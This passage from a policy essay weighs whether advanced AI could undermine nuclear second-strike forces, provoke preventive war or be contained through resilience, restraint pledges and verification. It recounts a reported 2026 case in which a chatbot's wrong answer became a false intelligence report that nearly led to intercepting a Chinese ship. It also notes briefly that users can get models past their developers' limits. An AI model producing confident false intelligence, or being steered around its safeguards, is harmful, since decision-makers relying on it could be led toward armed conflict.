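An attacker might also try to stop the launch order from getting through. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, have written about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they said they consider cyber attacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence, and the hardest to assess. But such an attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet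 Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

A first strike meant to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and each attempt to destroy one succeeds or fails independently. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 110, each attempt would have to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because one AI system would probably do most of the searching. For the same success rate per attempt, this makes destroying all 110 more likely, but a decoy that fooled the system once could also fool it everywhere.

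### Making the search affordable

Pimpale thinks these conditions have protected nuclear forces because meeting them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors will run out of money first. A country with a large AI lead might reverse that ratio by automating most of the design, analysis and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, while its rival's costs stayed the same. It could then afford satellites that watch the oceans and roads, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

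The evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration take up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to drop by two-thirds or more. Pimpale argues that it could, because research and administration often make components expensive too. A device for finding which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Even so, a tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. That might be enough for a country much richer than its rival, but not for one facing an equally rich one.

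Pimpale also expects the taboo to weaken, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and governments have been willing to start wars on that scale. This argument seems to give too little weight to the danger to the attacker. Kaysen's 1961 plan was also expected to kill far fewer Soviet citizens than the official plan, but it still left American cities at risk if a few Soviet weapons survived.

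Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's theory of war to a period in which AI automates research and military technology changes very quickly. States now keep many of their promises because they will have to deal with each other again, and a state that started a nuclear war would suffer for it. A state that expected soon to be beyond retaliation would lose that reason for restraint. Its rivals would know this, and if a new technology threatened to make their weapons useless, they might have an incentive to start a war before the technology was ready.

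Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this danger, in which there is no peaceful arrangement that every side would find worth keeping, from a failure to find such an arrangement when one exists. Leaders might overestimate their strength and demand too much, or the only workable deal might be too complicated and unfamiliar for anyone to trust in time.

AI might equally make nuclear war less likely, but the two possibilities do not cancel out. Cotton-Barratt imagines that the yearly risk is as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. If the risk is now 0.5 per cent a year, it would become either 0.05 or 5 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, five times today's level. The numbers are only an illustration, but somebody with no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk might still worry for this reason.

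### Countermeasures and a plan nobody can rehearse

In a chapter of the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, James Fearon objects to a style of argument in which people answer each proposed defence against an imagined AI capability by imagining a still more powerful AI. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research at once. Fearon instead asks what even a superintelligent system could not do. It could not predict which of two routes a general would take if the general chose by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it work out exactly how a complicated event would unfold if the information it needed did not exist.

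The side whose forces are being tracked can also respond, often cheaply. Crews can hide mobile launchers under netting, move them at night or under cloud, and build decoys. Navies can play recordings of submarines underwater. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not follow. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage other states to smuggle small nuclear weapons into the defended country, or to rely on weapons like Russia's nuclear torpedo. A state can also isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

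Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a state does not need equally good AI to do most of this. They also give the example of the Soviet Union, which was slow to respond when the US Navy was at times good at tracking its submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The US advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but it shows that hidden forces can become exposed for a while. They cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

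Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, and this seems to be the objection that AI is least able to remove. Engineers improve an air traffic system by running it every day and correcting what goes wrong, but a disarming strike happens once, depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and cannot be tried out on the enemy's real forces. Fearon does not see how AI could reliably estimate its probability of success. AI could run better simulations, but nobody would know whether they were better in the ways that mattered. Malware is also hard to test, because trying it on an enemy's nuclear command network might look like the beginning of the attack.

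Fearon relies on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from so many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond even the most advanced computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but his and Lalwani's case against a disarming strike does not depend on Geist's claim, because an attacker needs much more than a solution that probably works. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system, believe that it had identified every decoy, and then risk their own country's cities on a single use of it.

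Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very rapid improvement in AI. They say the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. Rivals would have years of notice if a country covered the ocean with sensors, but they might have none, and so not know they had to respond, if it only became much better at analysing the data it already collected. That country's government would still have to test the system, rewrite its plans and decide to trust them, which could take longer than the technical advance.

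### Dangerous ways to protect a deterrent

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether AI will break deterrence. They point out that nuclear warheads are old and fairly simple technology, that the weapons are not connected to a network, and that the sea distorts the sounds submarines make. But the systems that transmit launch orders may be open to attack. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine it as a god.

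Their conclusion depends on whether deterrence survives. If it does, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. Fearon makes the same point with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Nobody can safely invade it as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive. The winner might still gain a lot, however. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country with much better AI could expect to win more wars of that kind.

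If AI seems about to break deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect states to take desperate measures. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows. A government that feared AI-guided assassination might give that power to more people, any of whom could order a launch by mistake. Other countries might copy the Dead Hand system. A weak state could even threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and ruin the global climate.

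The other authors expect milder versions of the same thing. Winter-Levy notes that launchers driven faster to avoid detection will have more accidents, and that crews who stay off the radio are harder to control. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launch on warning, and thinks these could appear before anyone has built the satellites or interceptors. Fearon is the most doubtful that AI will make a disarming strike possible, but accepts that the measures states take to restore their confidence could be dangerous. All of them think fear of AI could make nuclear war more likely even if the feared capability never came.

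### Disagreements about facts and about leaders

Pimpale and Fearon disagree partly about facts. Pimpale thinks the attacker's main problem is expense, while Fearon thinks it is missing information. More money buys more satellites, but their operators still can't tell which of two identical trucks is carrying a missile. They also disagree about how much the leading country can gain before others catch up. Pimpale's argument depends on a large lead that lasts through years of construction, and the American lead over China in 2026 was only about three months. The gap could widen if AI began to improve itself quickly, but on present evidence a rival would have similar tools long before the interceptors were in orbit.

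Some of their other disagreements are about what leaders would risk, and better engineering studies would not settle them. A strike that destroyed 99 per cent of China's warheads instead of 90 would leave about six instead of 60. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists consider even the better result nearly useless, since a handful of warheads can kill millions. American policy has long been based on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who believed that might consider a strike that Fearon would call unthinkable, even if the two agreed on all the facts.

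Winter-Levy thinks leaders will fear nuclear war more than losing an AI race, because they know what a nuclear war looks like. This is plausible in calm times. Cotton-Barratt has less faith in leaders' judgement under pressure, when technology is changing within months and nobody has experienced anything similar. Fearon's guess falls between these views. He thinks a planned strike out of the blue is unlikely, and that the greater danger is two frightened governments in a severe crisis.

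Lalwani's sceptical president depends on one further assumption, which is that somebody tells the president that the claim comes from an AI system.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes how an AI error nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military identified the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and called the operation off.

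*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake spread. The analyst, at Special Operations Command, queried a chatbot with intelligence about the ship's cargo list. It drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and its answer about what the ship was carrying was wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this answer up in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out to others. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

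The story rests entirely on anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length. Four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

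The claim that the incident risked war is an inference. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and CNN's reporters wrote that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have led to an armed conflict. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes much further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to answer the boarding with force, the fighting to escalate, and one side to use nuclear weapons on a very large scale. Nobody knows how likely even the first of these steps was.

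An older mistake suggests some caution about the bigger claims. In 1993 American officials were convinced that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but the incident also shows that intelligence agencies could be wrong about a cargo without using AI.

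AI made the error in 2026 harder to notice because the report looked like any other. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the models even when they know the answer is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Officials did eventually check the report, which is some support for the view that people look harder when the stakes rise, but they checked it only when the operation was about to begin.

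This was more like the mistaken preventive attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model, which hit states that are not building a bomb, than a false warning of attack. Nobody is reported to have thought that China was about to strike. The same kind of error would be more dangerous in a report that a rival was fuelling its missiles.

### When a false warning meets an exposed force

A false warning is a mistake about what the enemy is doing now. It may last only minutes, and it can happen even when both sides' forces are secure, as it did in 1983. A real loss of second-strike capability, by contrast, changes what an attack could achieve. It can last for years, and it gives the stronger side a reason to strike even if everyone's information is correct. Secure forces do not prevent false warnings, but they make it much safer to wait and see whether a warning is true.

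Ellsberg's comparison shows how the two could combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if it were struck first, 10 if it struck first and disarmed the enemy, and 90 if it struck first but failed to disarm the enemy. The last column gives the probability of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting.

| Chance that a first strike disarms the enemy | Expected loss from striking | Critical risk |
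|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 18 | 18% |

A leader in a crisis thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy is about to attack. The warning system detects nine out of ten real attacks, but also gives a false alarm in one out of ten crises where no attack is coming. If it reports an attack, the leader should raise the estimate to about 32 per cent. A leader with no hope of disarming the enemy would still wait. A leader who expected a first strike to disarm the enemy nine times out of ten would wait if there was no warning but attack if there was one, even though the warning was about twice as likely to be false as true.

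The 90 per cent in the table is also only a belief. If an AI system had overstated it and the real chance was 10 per cent, the leader would attack expecting to lose 18 and would lose 82 on average. As Fearon points out, such an attack cannot be rehearsed. That should make leaders doubt the estimate, but it also means that only the attack itself would prove the estimate wrong.

A state whose weapons seem exposed may have no prospect of disarming its enemy, but if it expects to lose its missiles by waiting, it has a reason to launch on warning. It might also send its launchers out of their garrisons to hide. An enemy using AI to watch for signs of attack could mistake this for preparation to strike, starting the kind of spiral that Schelling described.

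Fearon sees one way that AI could discourage a first strike. If each side suspected that the other had broken into its military networks, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would go as planned, so both would have a reason not to begin one. During an alarm, however, the same suspicion could make leaders doubt their own communications. They might worry that an order to retaliate would not get through later, and feel that they had to give it at once.

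## Proposals for getting through the arrival of advanced AI

A leader who fears a rival's AI has to weigh how likely an attack is to succeed, what losses it would bring and how bad the future looks without an attack. Most proposals for keeping the peace try to change one of these factors. The speed of AI development affects all of them, because it determines how long the dangerous period lasts and how much time governments have to prepare.

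### Faster or slower

In the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous. Governments that cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do assume the worst and misread one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962. AGI might help, because leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and how the other side would interpret them. Kreps therefore thinks fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided other governments can follow it through published test results, the size of training runs and data centres' energy use.

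Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners. Outside testers now often get only days or weeks with a new model, while companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. Three leading developers have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. If armies adopt AI under similar pressure, two sides' automated systems could react to each other and start a "flash war" before any human understood what was happening. A government might also believe it had only weeks left to stop a rival. Cold War leaders had years to learn to live with nuclear weapons, and they still set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

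Kreps and Brundage assumed very different timetables. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The state of AI in late 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Brundage's date may still be too early, but an ambiguous period lasting into the 2040s now seems much less likely.

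The case for hurrying is weaker when the wait is already short. Suppose that ambiguity brings a 2 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is about 33 per cent over twenty years and about 10 per cent over five, so cutting the wait from twenty years to five is worthwhile unless haste raises the yearly risk to about 8 per cent. Cutting a three-year wait to two lowers the total risk only from about 6 per cent to 4, and haste cancels that gain if it raises the yearly risk to 3 per cent.

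Visible progress may also frighten people. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that news of Anthropic's Mythos model can hardly have reassured China's leader, Xi Jinping. Anthropic had announced the capabilities of a model that China did not have. Better information can prevent misjudgements, but it cannot solve the commitment problem. Faster progress also makes a shift in power more abrupt. Kreps's argument is most convincing for rivals that are roughly equal and afraid mainly because they don't know they are equal.

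In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one country a decisive advantage. He adds that many discoveries will take years to test and turn into products. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too, which would give Beijing little reason to attack. He accepts that this could change if leaders came to believe a decisive threshold was near.

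### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller's chapter for Perry World House sorts ways to avert an attack on AI development into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Each could change the decision of the one leader who attacked in the earlier example, where an attack would prevent an expected harm of 36 but bring losses of 25. The table starts from that case, and each later row changes one number, which leads the leader to wait. The last row shows the effect of making the worried state itself more resilient.

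| Measure | Chance the attack works | Chance of domination | Harm from domination | Harm the attack prevents | Cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 100 | 36 | 25 |
| Protect | 30% | 73% | 100 | 22 | 25 |
| Threaten | 50% | 73% | 100 | 36 | 40 |
| Reassure | 50% | 49% | 100 | 24 | 25 |
| Ride out | 50% | 73% | 60 | 22 | 25 |

To protect its AI industry, a country can defend its data centres, hide or disperse them, secure its software and keep spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It pays for most of this in advance, and some measures slow its own research. An attacker can still target whatever remains exposed, such as a power line, a chip factory or a researcher. Protection also deters only attacks that cost something. If a cyberattack is almost free, even a 1 per cent chance of success may make it worth trying. Mueller's first approach includes destroying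 an enemy's means of attack before it can use them, which could start the war the approach is meant to prevent.

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for forces meant to deter China. The threat is most believable against a large, open attack. A promise to destroy the attacker's AI in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own programme to stop the leader's. Harsher threats are hard to believe as a response to minor sabotage, and if a red line is precise, an enemy knows how far it can safely go. Threats also do little to deter a saboteur who doesn't expect to be identified.

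Reassuring a rival makes waiting look better to it than striking first. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative made them desperate. The United States could offer joint AI development or be more open about its plans. It could even leave its own data centres vulnerable, so that others could punish it for misusing AI. But a country's reputation changes slowly, its rivals notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and the country can later withdraw the benefits it offered. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

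Some of these measures undermine one another. A country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival, and sharing technology to calm the rival may help it attack. Backup capacity and better ways of tracing attackers have few such drawbacks, so Mueller finds them especially attractive. The expense may partly pay for itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses several scenarios to explore the costs of AI risks and suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge.

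Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This requires almost nothing of the government, but AI companies have more influence over expectations than it does and can attract investment by exaggerating. He notes that China might not want to attack. If its leaders plan to let the United States develop AGI first and then make better use of it, spying would serve them better than sabotage.

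### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller build their "AGI Rideout" strategy around resilience. They think the belief that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, without disrupting American progress.

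This proposal is modelled on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once their forces could survive one. In the table, riding out a rival's lead reduces the harm from the rival's success from 100 to 60. A government can do this without trusting its rival or knowing how close the rival is to AGI, which is a large advantage over MAIM. If American leaders expected to withstand a Chinese lead, they would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. A more resilient American industry would also give Chinese leaders less reason to think an attack on it would succeed.

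The Cold War comparison is limited because submarines and silos protected missiles from weapons that engineers understood fairly well, while a country trying to ride out AGI would have to counter weapons that nobody has yet designed. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear forces protect a state only temporarily, because without a comparable AI base it could not strengthen its deterrent quickly enough and would eventually lose its power. If that is right, only a country close to the lead can ride out AGI, and it has to keep racing to stay there.

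Mazarr proposes a similar plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", which explicitly includes investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. It also includes better intelligence, stronger infrastructure and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. Both countries could follow this plan and still appear to each other to be racing. American defences against AI-enabled weapons could also worry China for the same reason a partial missile shield does.

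### Promising not to exploit a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Two things make this extreme case of the commitment problem especially hard. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Leaders' aims may also change, because new people take office or the prospect of dominance tempts those already there.

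A public promise can bind a government if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's models to show that the penalty must be at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from domination. If the gain is 50 and the penalty 20, such a government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. The real penalty might be small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to.

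Spending money to show good intentions would be even less convincing. An aggressive government would willingly spend as much as a peaceful one, because it expects to dominate everyone later and so has the most to gain from avoiding a preventive attack.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would lose them if it broke its promise. But depositing enough chips might be politically impossible, and a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force, although the host country could try to destroy them first.

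Congress could make a sudden attack harder by requiring the president to consult it beforehand, or by tightening the rules that let presidents hide covert action from most members. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over within a day.

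AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that say how their models should behave. This would be a useful signal but not a guarantee, because users can still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A model that refused to design a weapon might still help with ordinary research that led to one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Foreign governments would also want proof that the United States had no secret models, which might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country.

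The most speculative proposals build restraint into machines. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an enemy attack. Another device would cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Both would need a reliable way to determine who had attacked whom, and each government would have a reason to deceive them. An enemy might fake an American attack to shut the data centres down. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. The rival would still want to know that the United States had no missiles without this limit.

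Patell and Guest do not expect these measures to fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to exploit it, but they are more optimistic about a rival with doubts. The 73 per cent in the table could also describe a government that is 90 per cent sure of each of three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would then get it, and that it would exploit it. If American promises lower only the last figure, to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to the 49 per cent in the "Reassure" row. So a promise that a rival only partly believes may be enough to prevent an attack when the decision is close, but it would do little if the rival expected to lose little by attacking. Some measures could even alarm a rival. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might lead it to think that the United States expects to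 have such weapons soon.

### Agreements and how to check them

Governments would find promises easier to believe if they could check them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing for Perry World House, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but to find out what an AI model is for, they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. American forces used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, during the war with Iran, which shows how little may separate military and civilian use.

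Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, without limiting AI as a whole. Military systems might carry a digital mark, use special chips, run on separate networks or keep records that explain their decisions. Members would supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. American chemical companies, for example, could have lost $600 million a year if they had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

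Making weapons easier to recognise has a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put many missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets still stood above ground. This let observers tell the two apart, although the superpowers had not done it to help inspectors.

With a working cartel, governments would have less reason to assume the worst about every foreign data centre. But while a digital mark can show that a system is military, its absence does not prove that a system is civilian, because a state could secretly give its army an unmarked copy of a commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel is possible only if cheating brings small, short-lived advantages and the first state with AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, a preventive attack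 would be much less tempting even without a cartel.

Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI version of the IAEA, but Brundage wants a system of checks modelled partly on the agency. He would begin with computer chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Owners would account for how they used their chips, and inspectors would try to reduce the computing power left unaccounted for, known as "dark compute". Suppose a country has a million chips and can account for 95 per cent of them. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, the other 50,000 could finish it in six. If better algorithms halved the work, those 50,000 could finish in three. Inspectors would therefore have to tolerate less dark compute as AI research advanced.

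Brundage suggests that countries punish violations with trade restrictions, remote shutdown of chips and, in extreme cases, military action. He distinguishes the military action from an ordinary preventive attack because it would enforce clear standards. This distinction matters if the target had accepted the standards and the evidence of a violation, but a government that disputed either might see no difference.

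In a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson calls for an arms control agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would work together to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and companies would stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson fears that Chinese leaders may act before the United States can use its lead against them. He thinks their most obvious move would be to take control first of Taiwan's trade, perhaps by claiming the right to collect its customs duties, and then of its chip factories.

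Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But Chinese leaders might refuse because a freeze would leave the United States ahead. American leaders would have to give up their stated aim of "global AI dominance".

Ferguson offers no way to check compliance with such an agreement. According to his paper, Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, which would leave little time to negotiate one. Inspectors would also have to look for stolen copies of the models. Keeping advanced models from the public might limit their misuse, but it would make progress harder to follow, creating the ambiguity that Kreps fears.

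An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists might be easier to reach. Fearon expects AI to do more to help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons than to overturn nuclear deterrence. He thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Root's model supports this view. But the research would be hard to monitor because much of it is also useful in medicine. Such an agreement would also do little to reduce the two countries' fear of each other.

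### What governments have adopted

Governments have so far adopted modest measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks some AI companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. In March the White House had urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and the existing federal centre for AI standards had a budget of just $10 million. The American defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include proposing safeguards against misuse. Patell and Guest suggest the committee could affirm that the United States will not use AI to strike first.

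The United States has gone much further in restricting China's access to advanced chips, but it has done so to stay ahead. Anthropic has called for policies that would secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A longer lead may make American leaders feel safer, but it gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear what the United States will do with it.

No government has publicly adopted the escrow arrangement or the AI cartel, and Ferguson saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. In November 2024, however, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses part of the danger of a flash war, but it includes no means of verification and does not cover cyber or conventional attacks.
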